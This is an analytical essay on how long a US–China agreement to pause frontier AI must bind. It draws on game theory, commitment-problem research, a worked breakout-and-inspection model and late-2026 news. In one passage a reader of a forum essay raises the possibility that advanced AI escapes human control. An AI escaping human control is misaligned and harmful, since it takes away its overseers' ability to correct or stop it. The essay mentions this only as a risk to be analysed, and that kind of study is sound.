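# How long a commitment must bind to end an AI race

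## Why the length of a commitment matters in an AI race

An AI race is a contest in which companies or states hurry to build more powerful artificial intelligence because each expects to be worse off if it comes second. In 2026 the main contestants are American and Chinese, and they compete over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Some of the people who build these systems think racing is dangerous because it tempts developers to skimp on safety and could give the winner more power than anyone should have. One remedy is an agreement to pause development.

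If Washington and Beijing agreed to stop advancing frontier AI, they would still have to decide whether the commitment should last six months, five years or permanently. A six-month commitment would be easy to sign but might expire before anything has become safer. A five-year commitment would bind an American president who has not yet been elected. A permanent one would require both governments to give up a technology whose value neither can estimate.

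### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists often model a race as a prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose separately, and each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The table below shows the game for two powers, A and B. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B.

| | B holds back | B races |
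|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. So A races either way, B reasons the same way, and they end with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. The figures are invented, but any others ranked in the same order give the same result.

Signing a promise doesn't change the payoffs in the table, because a side that breaks it can still get the 5. The 5 stands for a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose a lasting outcome of its choice on rivals. Under an agreement, a side gets that lead through a breakout, which means resuming restricted AI development, openly or in secret, while its rival still holds back.

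But a breakout takes time, and the rival may notice. Let *p* be the chance that it succeeds before the rival can answer, and assume that a failed breakout returns both powers to the race, with a payoff of 1 each. Breaking out against a rival who keeps the agreement is then worth 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, while holding back is worth 3. When *p* is below one half, each power does better to keep the agreement as long as the other does, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

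Fear that B will cheat can end the agreement even if A would rather keep it. If B breaks out while A holds back, A's expected payoff is only 1 − *p*, less than the 1 it would get by racing too. A's decision therefore depends on *q*, its estimate of the probability that B will cheat. Holding back remains A's better choice as long as *q* is below (2 − 4*p*)/(2 − 3*p*). If a breakout has a 25% chance of success, A should keep to the agreement until it thinks B is 80% likely to cheat. If the chance of success is 40%, that threshold falls to 50%, even though A would still prefer the agreement to its own shot at winning. The exact thresholds depend on the invented figures, but whatever the figures, the more likely a breakout is to succeed, the less suspicion it takes to end the agreement.

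In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a larger lead is always better. Qian thinks the problem is more psychological than technical, and examines the advantages that Americans commonly credit to China, including talent and electricity. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China's plentiful electricity cannot make up for its lack of advanced chips. Qian thinks neither talent nor electricity would let China turn an American slowdown into a lead.

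That is decent evidence about the visible race, but weaker evidence about a secret programme, which would not show up in published benchmarks. In the calculation above, a mistaken fear affects A exactly as much as a justified one. Both sides also have this fear. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its edge over China. Qi (2026) reported his remark in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The article also quoted Chinese experts, who saw both the American calls for a slowdown and the American refusals as ways of containing China.

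### One agreement, month by month

The length of the commitment matters because *p*, the chance that a breakout works, changes over time. The example below uses a single imagined agreement between A and B, again with invented numbers.

Suppose a commitment has a term of 24 months, meaning that it is fixed for that long before it expires or comes up for renewal. Breakout time, the time from the start of a breakout until it yields a decisive advantage, is 12 months. A power taken by surprise needs 4 months to restart its own programme far enough to deny its rival that advantage. This leaves a response window of 8 months, within which the power must detect the breakout to respond in time. The danger period, during which a breakout could still yield a decisive advantage, ends at month 30, by which time both powers have defences that no head start can overcome. A decision to change the commitment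 takes effect after a revision delay of 6 months.

| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agreement takes effect |
| 6 | B secretly breaks out |
| 14 | A's last chance to detect the breakout and answer in time |
| 18 | B gains a decisive advantage if A has not answered; also the last month to decide on an extension that will be in force when the term ends |
| 24 | The term ends |
| 30 | The danger period ends |

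One weakness of this agreement is that A may discover B's cheating too late. Eight months is plenty of time if A's inspectors work inside B's data centres, but it may be far too little if A must rely on spies and satellite photographs. An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026), a magazine on military affairs, points out that AI is a general-purpose technology with civilian and military uses, which makes cheating hard to detect and states unwilling to disclose what they have. A longer term would not change either of these.

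The other weakness is that the commitment is too short. Between months 24 and 30, either power may race without breaking any promise, while a head start could still decide the outcome. Both know this when they sign, so both have reason to stockpile chips and plan for a race well before month 24. They could agree to extend the commitment, but the six-month delay on revisions means they must decide by month 18.

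The same delay that makes extension awkward also protects the parties. Suppose B decides to leave at month 10 and must give six months' notice. B has to hold back until month 16, while A needs only four months to get ready. B gains nothing by leaving openly, so it would have to cheat. A slow exit can therefore partly substitute for a long term, as long as the side that wants to leave observes the delay.

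On these numbers, a 30-month commitment is enough, and a permanent one would add no security. More generally, a commitment need only outlast the danger period, but this holds only under certain formal conditions, including conditions on how the gains from a breakout are spread over time. The result also depends heavily on the 30-month figure, which negotiators would have to estimate. When the danger period ends depends on the speed of takeoff, the period when AI speeds up AI research, from fully automated coding to AI better than the top human experts. A fast takeoff shortens breakout time and, with it, the response window.

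A temporary commitment shortens the danger period only if something changes while it holds. If both powers stop at month 0 and resume at month 24 from where they left off, with nothing learned about safety and no better means of inspection, the pause has delayed the danger period by two years without shortening it.

### Why nobody wants to promise for longer

A longer commitment has greater drawbacks, starting with the benefits of AI that both sides forgo, so negotiators have reason to tie its length to the danger period rather than make it permanent. Both governments talk about those benefits constantly. Trump has vowed to permit no rules that would "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology", according to VOA, the American state broadcaster. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, told a forum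 in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount." The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the South China Morning Post, adds that he would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, not AI progress as a whole.

Gao's distinction raises another risk, that of getting the terms wrong. An agreement has to define what it forbids. Gao would define this by what a system can do to itself; another negotiator might use the amount of compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI). Either definition could prove wrong within a year or two, catching harmless work or missing the dangerous kind. A longer term would bind the signatories to the mistake for longer, and a long revision delay would also slow its correction. War on the Rocks expects deep uncertainty about the military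 value of AI, together with the pace of innovation, to make great powers reluctant to accept any constraint. A short term is one way to make a constraint less frightening.

Outsiders who never signed the agreement can also catch up. If an outsider C is 18 months behind A and B when they stop in the imagined agreement, and C keeps going, it draws level at month 18, a year before the danger period ends. From then on, C benefits from A and B holding back. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the same point about a slowdown among companies in democratic countries, with China as the outsider. In a passage Qian quotes, he says the slowdown "will be limited by the lead that US companies have".

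The danger period sets the minimum length of a commitment, and the outsiders' lag sets the maximum. If the maximum is shorter than the minimum, no length works, and the signatories must either bring the outsiders in or find a way to hold them back. This is a strong reason to want the United States and China in the same agreement, since each would worry the other most as an outsider.

### Where the two governments stood in late 2026

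So far, the United States and China have made no commitment of any length to hold back. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they advance their models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed. The two governments rejected the idea within days of each other. On 14 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering and confrontation would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and said that the United States must beat China, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*.

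They did agree on something smaller. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI) and a channel through which the two countries could tell each other about serious incidents. War on the Rocks notes that these measures don't restrain either country's AI development and have no enforcement or verification, and compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures such as the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963. Such measures can be useful to rivals, but they are easy to drop. In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop sharing the information about its armed forces that the Vienna Document, a European agreement, called for.

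Even the modest version has been slow to take shape. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at the outset that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads on relations with China, set out plans for exchanges on testing advanced models before release and on keeping them under human control. He did not say whether the channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents to tell each other about. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the September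 results might already be close to the most that the relationship could bear, because the United States is ahead and China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Both can therefore still hope for the payoff of 5 in the table.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. He said this had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found that no written statement from the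 talks mentioned the understanding, and neither government has explained how it would work or who would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even if both sides honour it fully, the understanding limits one use of AI and does not restrict the development of more powerful AI.

Meanwhile, the competition intensified on 16 November, three days before the meeting, when the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips that companies rent remotely. Two Chinese ministries objected. Trump did say after the talks that both leaders wanted AI regulation, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, which cited Fox News. This seems inconsistent with his declared opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", and no proposal followed.

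The news since Shenzhen has not changed this. In December The Free Press Journal reported that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, and that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen. The Chinese experts at the Hong Kong forum rejected a slowdown but saw room for the two countries to cooperate on incidents. One of them, Gong Ke, wanted the governments to start by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident. The two presidents expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

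The United States and China do make each other time-limited promises about trade. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and in November China renewed its suspension of a 24% tariff on American goods for two months. A term that short works for tariffs because importers notice a new tariff at once, the other government can match it quickly, and two months of extra duties give neither side lasting dominance over the other. A pause in frontier AI would need a longer term, or a slower withdrawal process, to the extent that a breakout is harder to detect and respond to.

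## The argument that a promise need only outlast the danger

Bargains are hard to strike when one side will soon be much stronger than the other. Both sides would prefer a deal to a fight, but the side that grows stronger will have good reason to break the deal, no court can enforce it, and the other side knows this. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

### When tomorrow's power undoes today's promise

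In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational states ever fight, given that war destroys things both of them value. Two states that agree about their odds of winning could divide the stakes accordingly and avoid the destruction. They may fail to do so because they hide their strength and resolve, or because they can't trust each other's promises, which is the commitment problem. In Fearon's model of preventive war, state A is weak now and will soon be stronger. In each period A makes a demand, and state B accepts it or fights. Once A is strong, it will demand the most that B would give up to avoid a war. While it is weak, A would gladly promise to ask for less later, since the promise might prevent an attack, but B has no reason to believe it.

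Suppose the stakes are worth 1 a year, and each year counts for 90% as much as the year before. A's chance of winning a war is 40% now and 60% from next year on, and a war would cost B 2. If B fights now, it can expect 4. If B accepts peace, the most A can do is hand over everything this year, after which a stronger A takes 80% of the stakes every year, and B ends up with 2.8. So B fights. If A's chance were going to rise only to 45%, peace would be worth up to 4.15 to B, and B would take it. The general condition for war is

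δ*w*₂ − *w*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, *c* is B's cost of war, and δ is the weight of next year relative to this one.

B attacks here because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even though it doesn't fear that A will attack. Fearon's example is 1914, when German and Austrian leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but the promise would have been worthless because Austria would have had to put up with whatever Russia did there once Russia was stronger. Fearon doubts that this logic caused the war by itself, but he thinks it made German leaders much more willing to risk one.

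Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same mechanism behind preventive wars, surprise attacks and quarrels over territory that makes its owner stronger. Let *M*₁ and *M*₂ be what each side can secure by force, and *S* everything at stake. Bargaining breaks down when

δ*M*₁(next period) − *M*₁(now) > *S* − [*M*₁(now) + *M*₂(now)].

If war destroys a fraction *f* of the stakes and both sides are patient, a jump of Δ in one side's chance of winning leads to war when Δ(1 − *f*) > *f*. The left-hand term is the shift in power over one period, and the right-hand term is the surplus that a peaceful deal saves. If *f* is one fifth, the jump has to exceed 25 percentage points. A state that makes the same gain gradually can keep its rival from attacking by making concessions along the way, so the speed of the shift matters as well as its size.

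A breakout during a fast takeoff could produce the kind of power shift Powell describes. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to the race for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and predicts that commitment problems will create a serious risk of pre-emptive war shortly before one state gets there. The same reasoning supports a temporary promise, because neither side needs the other's promise once no head start could produce a large, quick shift in power.

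This argument assumes that something makes the parties keep the promise in the meantime. The states in Fearon's account cannot bind themselves at all, so a one-year promise between them would be as empty as a permanent one. A pause has to be safe for an honest party during the term, when the other side announces it is leaving, and on the day the term ends.

### What makes a term long enough

Write *b* for breakout time, *d* for the time it takes to detect a breakout, and *r* for the time the other power needs to restart its own programme. While the term runs, the honest side can answer a secret breakout in time if

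*d* + *r* < *b*.

This is the detection condition. It can be rewritten as *d* < *b* − *r*, where *b* − *r* is the response window, which was 8 months in the imagined agreement between A and B. Nobody knows *d* in advance, so the chance *p* that a breakout succeeds is the chance that detection takes longer than the window. That chance had to stay below one half when a decisive advantage was worth 5, and would have to stay below 5% if it were worth 41. The inequality does not include the length of the term.

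A power that leaves openly spares its rival the work of detection. It can also use the revision delay, *n*, to get ready, by buying chips, hiring researchers and writing code that it will run on the first permitted day. If those preparations cut its breakout time from *b* to *b*′, the rival can still answer in time when

*n* + *b*′ > *r*.

The exit condition is that the rival can restart before a party that withdraws breaks out. Suppose preparation cuts breakout time from 12 months to 3, and the rival needs 4 months to restart. If withdrawal takes effect immediately, the rival is a month too late. If a party must give six months' notice before it is free of the agreement, the rival has five months to spare.

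That holds only if the rival may use the delay to restart. Suppose instead that the agreement binds both sides until the notice runs out, and that three and a half of the rival's four months consist of training runs the agreement forbids. Both powers then start training on the same day, the leaver needs three months and the rival three and a half, and no notice period, however long, closes the gap. A drafter can fix this by releasing the other party as soon as one gives notice. But then leaving openly gives the rival a head start, so a government that wants out has more reason to cheat in secret, and the agreement again depends on detecting cheating.

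The remaining requirement, the expiry condition, concerns the day the term ends. Let *G*(*t*) be what a power can expect to gain by breaking away in month *t*, allowing for the chance of failure, and *V*(*t*) what it can expect from continued restraint. For a term of length *T* to be enough,

*G*(*t*) ≤ *V*(*t*) for every month *t* from *T* onwards.

If a side would still gain more by breaking away in month *T*, the term has only postponed the race. It may also have made the race worse, because any compute and knowledge the two sides stockpiled in the meantime form an overhang that allows a sudden jump when the pause ends. If the right to inspect lapses with the promise, *d* increases immediately, so an agreement can satisfy the detection condition until its last day and fail it the day after.

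### Three prizes

How long *T* has to be depends on how the prize for breaking away changes over time. Suppose continued restraint is always worth 10 to each power, and the promise works perfectly while it lasts. In the table, one invented prize halves every six months, one stays the same and one doubles every six months.

| Month | Fading prize | Lasting prize | Growing prize |
|---|---|---|---|
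| 0 | 40 | 40 | 5 |
| 6 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| 12 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| 18 | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| 24 | 2.5 | 40 | 80 |

The fading prize drops to the value of restraint in month 12, so a 12-month term is enough. For any prize that fades this way, the term needed is the halving time multiplied by log₂(*G*₀/*V*), where *G*₀ is the prize at the start and *V* is the value of restraint. Raising the prize from 40 to 80 would add only six months to the term, while raising the halving time from 6 months to 12 would double the term to 24 months. Negotiators can therefore badly misjudge how much a decisive advantage is worth with relatively little effect on the term needed, but any error in the halving time changes the term proportionally.

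A lasting prize never becomes safe, so a ten-year commitment leads to a race in the eleventh year unless the parties use the ten years to reduce the prize.

With the growing prize, each power does better by holding back until month 6 and by breaking away from then on. A six-month commitment would therefore end just as the two powers began to need it. Signing early still makes sense, because a promise is easiest to get before anyone is tempted, but it has to last until something reverses the prize's growth. If the prize peaked at 40 in month 18 and then halved every six months, the danger period would run from month 6 to month 30. The 12-month term that is long enough for the fading prize would end with this prize at 20 and still rising.

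The argument is easier to make when the prize fades over time, but the prize in AI may not. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, solves a model in which compute keeps growing during a pause and shortens the response window, so the temptation to break the agreement rises over time. The prize might fade if the knowledge behind a head start leaked to rivals within months, or if both sides spent the pause building defences.

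The claim that a short term works when gains are "front-loaded" is ambiguous, because the gains could come from breaking the agreement or from keeping it, and the two have opposite effects. With the fading prize, the gains from breaking the agreement come early, so a short term covers the period when they are large. The gains from keeping an agreement can also come early, for instance when both sides save money on cancelled data centres and exchange the most useful safety research in the first few months. After that, they have less to lose by leaving. Suppose the prize for breaking away is a steady 8, while the value of continued restraint starts at 20 and halves every six months. Restraint is worth more at signing, but breaking away becomes the better option just before month 8. A drafter who wants the agreement to last would hold some of the benefits back until late in the term.

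### What could end the danger period

For the danger period to end, something has to lower the prize, raise the value of restraint or make a breakout fail.

Defences reduce what a country gains by winning the race. If both countries have repaired the software that runs their power grids and armed forces, a rival with better AI has fewer ways to turn its lead into control. Deterrence can do the same, because a country whose nuclear weapons the leader's AI cannot disable may fall far behind and still refuse the leader's demands, so the lead would not be decisive. Both protections can weaken as AI improves, so the expiry condition has to hold against the systems a power could build after the term.

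Cheap verification affects the detection condition. It makes the prize unreachable but no smaller, so inspectors have to stay after the limits on development expire. A treaty could set a short term for the limits and a long one for inspection.

Safety knowledge, meaning knowledge of how to keep advanced AI under control, has a more awkward effect. Gaining it is one of the main reasons for a pause, since it makes later development less likely to end in catastrophe. But it also makes breaking out of the agreement more attractive. Suppose that controlling the first superintelligence is worth 50, and that a power which rushes to build one has a 20% chance of keeping control of it. Rushing then has an expected value of 10, no better than restraint. If two years of shared research raise that chance to 80%, the expected value rises to 40, so the pause has made the agreement less stable even though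 it has made AI safer. Safety knowledge can end the danger of an accident, but ending the danger of a breakout also requires defences or verification.

Fearon also suggests that a rising state may gain by giving away or limiting some of its new strength, because doing so can spare it an attack. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which other powers expected territory when one of them gained some, as an example. An AI equivalent would be a leader that shares its models, or the income from them, so that being ahead matters less.

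### Does a known end date ruin the promise?

The most familiar objection to a fixed term comes from game theory. Suppose both powers know that month 24 is the last. In month 24 neither can punish cheating later, so both race. In month 23 both know they will race the next month whatever they do, so restraint gains them nothing and they race then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, back to month 1. When two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times, betrayal in every round is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies that neither player would want to abandon alone.

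The conclusion depends on the dilemma having just one equilibrium. Benoît and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that under weak conditions a long enough game with a fixed end can sustain, on average, almost any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee for itself. In *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, Benoît and Krishna (1998) showed that it is enough for a single round to have at least two equilibria for each player, one better for that player than the other. Players can then reward good behaviour with the better equilibrium and punish cheating with the worse.

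The prisoner's dilemma fails this test, but a pause with good detection passes it. When the chance that a breakout succeeds is below one half, the game between A and B has two equilibria, one in which both hold back and get 3 each and one in which both race and get 1 each. Neither side gains by racing in the last month if the other holds back, so the unravelling never starts. If detection is poor, A and B are back in the prisoner's dilemma and the objection still applies.

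What happens after the term also matters. Benoît and Krishna treat every repeated game as a finite one followed by an "end-game", and show that cooperation can survive up to the end if the end-game holds a severe enough threat for each player. The United States and China will still have to deal with each other after a pause ends. Suppose cheating in the last month gains a country 2, and the two countries can afterwards settle into either friendly trade worth 6 to each or a hostile standoff worth 2. If cheating leads to the standoff, the cheater loses 4, which outweighs the gain. The threat is credible only if both outcomes are stable in their own right.

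Leaving the end date open does not by itself keep an agreement from unravelling. In an example from the same paper, two players each earn 2 per round if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat, while a lone cheat earns 5. The game has no set last round, but the chance of another round falls gradually towards one half. Late in the game, expected future cooperation is worth barely more than 2, while cheating gains 3. Cooperation therefore fails late, and because players foresee this, it fails from the start. If a lone cheat earns 4, the gain is only 2, and sufficiently patient players can cooperate throughout. When the gains from keeping an agreement come mostly early, players with little left to lose cheat whether or not the agreement has an end date.

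An uncertain end date does help sustain cooperation in ordinary repeated games. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, attaches little importance to last-round effects because they can disappear under small changes, such as when the players do not both know which round is last. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, showed that uncertainty about the other player's options, motives or behaviour can explain why people in experiments often cooperate for a while even though theory predicts they should not. Drafters could make a pause's end date uncertain by ending it when inspectors certify some result instead of on a fixed date.

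Renewal also keeps any particular month from being the last, but it weakens punishment. A cheat who knows that both sides will want a new agreement as soon as the old one collapses has less reason to fear a long race. Benoît and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, found that equilibria in games with a fixed end may be vulnerable to this problem. As the game grew longer, the equilibria that survived renegotiation led to either a single outcome or a range of efficient outcomes. So the possibility of renewal does not always destroy cooperation, but making renewal automatic weakens a treaty's power to deter cheating.

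All these replies depend on the victim of cheating surviving to punish it. Fearon's 1995 article gives a counterexample in which two gunslingers each prefer peace to an open gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. It makes no difference how many days they expect to share the town, because whoever is shot cannot retaliate.

The forum essay *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* makes a similar point about superintelligence, arguing that cooperation in repeated games relies on the game continuing, whereas the first power past a certain level of AI ends it for good. A footnote overstates this by claiming that cooperation requires a positive probability that the game lasts for ever. A game with a 1% chance of ending each month is certain to end eventually, yet players can still cooperate in it if they care enough about the months they are likely to get. Even if the footnote were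 right, the chance of the game lasting for ever would depend on whether the danger fades. If the chance that someone crosses the line stays at 2% a month, the chance that nobody crosses it in ten years is about 9%. If the 2% halves every six months, the chance that nobody ever crosses it is about 83%.

The author's stronger point is that the game would end by a player's choice, and that player would collect the prize. A longer horizon doesn't solve this gunslinger problem. Only a timely response does, so the argument depends heavily on the essay's claim about verification. The author holds that inspectors cannot tell dangerous research from ordinary software work until it crosses the threshold. One reader replied that governments could avoid building the most advanced chip factories and giant data centres, and that their absence would be easy to check. The author answered that the threshold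 concerns capability, and that a better algorithm might reach it with less compute. If the author is right, *d* has no upper limit and no term of any length is safe. If large data centres remain necessary, inspectors can count them.

The essay also applies a rule called minimax regret, under which a government chooses the action whose worst outcome it would regret least. The worst outcome of pausing is that a rival secretly wins, and the worst outcome of cheating is a finite penalty, so a government should cheat. The rule ignores probability, so the result is the same whether the chance that the rival cheats is 1% or 90%. The result also depends on the penalty being the smaller loss, and the author concedes in a footnote that a nuclear war would put this in question.

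The same reader raised the possibility that the AI escapes human control, so that nobody wins and breaking out early gains nothing. The author replied that a pause would then tempt the most reckless governments first. The reader also saw that the temptation returns as safety knowledge improves, and so counted ending a pause as a separate problem, even in a world that has solved the others.

### Longer promises take longer to negotiate

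Fearon's 1998 article contains a reason to prefer a short term that has nothing to do with breakouts. In his model, two states first bargain over which version of a deal to adopt and then have to enforce it. In the enforcement phase, a state that gets *z* a year from the deal could get *x* a year by cheating until the other side notices, and loses *c* a year once cooperation collapses. It keeps the deal if

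*id* ≤ ln[(*x* + *c*)/(*x* − *z*)]

where *d* is again the time to detection and *i* is the rate at which the state discounts the future. The less it discounts, the easier enforcement becomes. With *x* at 2, *z* at one half, *c* at 1 and a discount rate of 10% a year, the deal survives detection times of almost seven years. That is believable for a trade agreement, where cheating brings in a little each year. It would be a disastrous guide to a pause on AI, where a cheat who goes unnoticed for long enough collects everything at once and no longer has to worry about retaliation.

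Fearon's result about bargaining carries over better. Each state holds out for its preferred version of the deal, and the first to give in gets the worse one. The better version is worth more when the deal will last longer and the states care more about the future, so both are willing to wait longer. In the least efficient equilibrium of one of his examples, states that discount the future by 10% a year agree within a year about 63% of the time. At half that discount rate, his formula gives about 39%. If the gains from cooperation will run out at a known date, the states settle sooner on average when that date is nearer.

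The result comes from a model with only two possible deals. Fearon acknowledges that when states can make compromise offers, theory gives no clear answer, and in some models they agree at once. He also expects serious bargaining only where enforcement looks possible. Elsewhere, he expects governments to discuss how to monitor a deal, sign something vague or not negotiate at all. The Super Intelligence Dialogue fits that description, though two governments that wanted to keep racing might have produced the same thing.

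Slow bargaining over a pause is dangerous because both powers keep racing while they argue. A shorter promise might start sooner, but a string of short promises reopens the bargaining at every renewal. In Fearon's model, the state that suffers less from having no deal holds out longer and usually gets its way. If one power thinks it is winning the race, four six-month terms would give it three renewals at which to demand better conditions, while a single 24-month term would give it none until the term ended.

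## A worked model of a two-country pause

The conditions for a long enough term have so far relied on an assumed breakout time, which was fixed at 12 months in the agreement between A and B. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 preprint, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much breakout time shrinks each month as compute grows.

The starting numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose Plan A is the model's example of a pause. The follower is six months behind the leader and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed. Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. Anthropic's Claude helped derive the algebra and write the simulations under Gan's direction. A reader can check most of the game's arithmetic by hand, but the catch-up times come from the simulation.

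### How a six-month lead buys twelve months

Suppose both countries have stopped and the follower secretly starts again. It makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader already knows, for instance from published work or through poor security. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so

follower's speed = *a* + *kG*

where *a* is the speed of its own research, *G* is the gap in capability, and *k* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes in a month.

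Suppose the starting gap *G* is 100 units, the follower's own research closes *a* = 3.4 units a month, and diffusion closes a fraction *k* = 13.3% of the remaining gap each month. At first the follower gains 16.7 units a month, and at that speed it would catch up in six months. But it gains less from diffusion as the gap shrinks. After six months it is still 31 units behind and gaining only 7.5 units a month, so catching up takes another six months. In general, the follower catches up after ln(1 + *kG*/*a*)/*k* months.

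In the full simulation, growing compute and better AI speed up the follower's own research. To match the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up, diffusion has to supply 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share. In the simpler formula, a four-month lead with the same catch-up time implies 94%, and an eight-month lead implies 58%. The 12-month catch-up also rests on the assumption that the follower's own research is weak, equal to what 1.7% of the leader's compute could produce. A follower with stronger research would catch up sooner.

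### Why the time runs down

Gan counts a breakout as successful when the follower overtakes the stationary leader, so breakout time here is the catch-up time.

During the pause both countries stop training more capable systems but keep building data centres, and their compute doubles every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles each year as compute quadruples. A follower that breaks out after a year of honest compliance faces the same gap as on the first day, but its own research runs twice as fast, and it catches up in 8.61 months. After two years its research runs four times as fast, and it needs 5.74 months. Diffusion doesn't speed up, so catch-up time falls more slowly than research speed rises.

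Published benchmarks would not show any of this, because the gap between the two frozen frontiers stays the same. In Powell's theory of war, one side's growing strength alarms the other. In this model, the growth is in what the follower could do if it cheated, and the leader has to calculate it.

A fixed inspection standard therefore goes out of date. Suppose the negotiators require inspectors to detect a breakout within a year, which is about right at signing. The follower breaks out in month 12 of a 24-month pause, and the inspectors detect it ten months later. They have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they detected the breakout.

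As long as compute grows, the catch-up time falls towards zero. If the agreement also stopped both countries from adding chips, the follower's research capacity would stop growing and the catch-up time would stay constant during the pause. Gan treats compute growth as given, though companies barred from training larger models might well buy fewer chips. Better security would also help by slowing diffusion. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9.

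### What the two countries would pay for inspections

In the model, each country values its own survival at 1 and control over the outcome at 4, and the two split control equally unless one breaks out successfully. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe, in which a country loses everything it values, depends on how many countries race.

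| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival doesn't answer in time | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the rival breaks out | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without inspections this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race. To escape it, the leader proposes a level of monitoring and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower accepts, both countries pay their share of the monitoring cost in advance, and each then decides privately whether to keep the agreement.

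Monitoring intensity, *m*, is the average number of times a month that inspectors would uncover a breakout in progress. If the response window is *w* months, a breakout goes unnoticed throughout the window with probability e^(−*mw*). A country that gets away with it receives 3.2, and one that inspectors catch in time ends up in the race, with 1.0. Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

e^(−*mw*) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−*mw*)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

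which simplifies to *mw* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. The 2.2 is what a successful breakout gains over a race, and the 1.5 is what a mutual pause gains over a race. Gan uses their logarithm as the measure of temptation. The shorter the window, the more intense the monitoring has to be.

Monitoring also has to be worth buying. One unit of intensity costs each country 27, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. That limits *m* to 1.5/27, or 0.0556, about one finding every 18 months. Putting the two requirements together, the agreement can hold only while the response window is at least

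0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months.

The table follows the follower's window through the pause, on the assumption that the leader can restart immediately.

| Months of compliance | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
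| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

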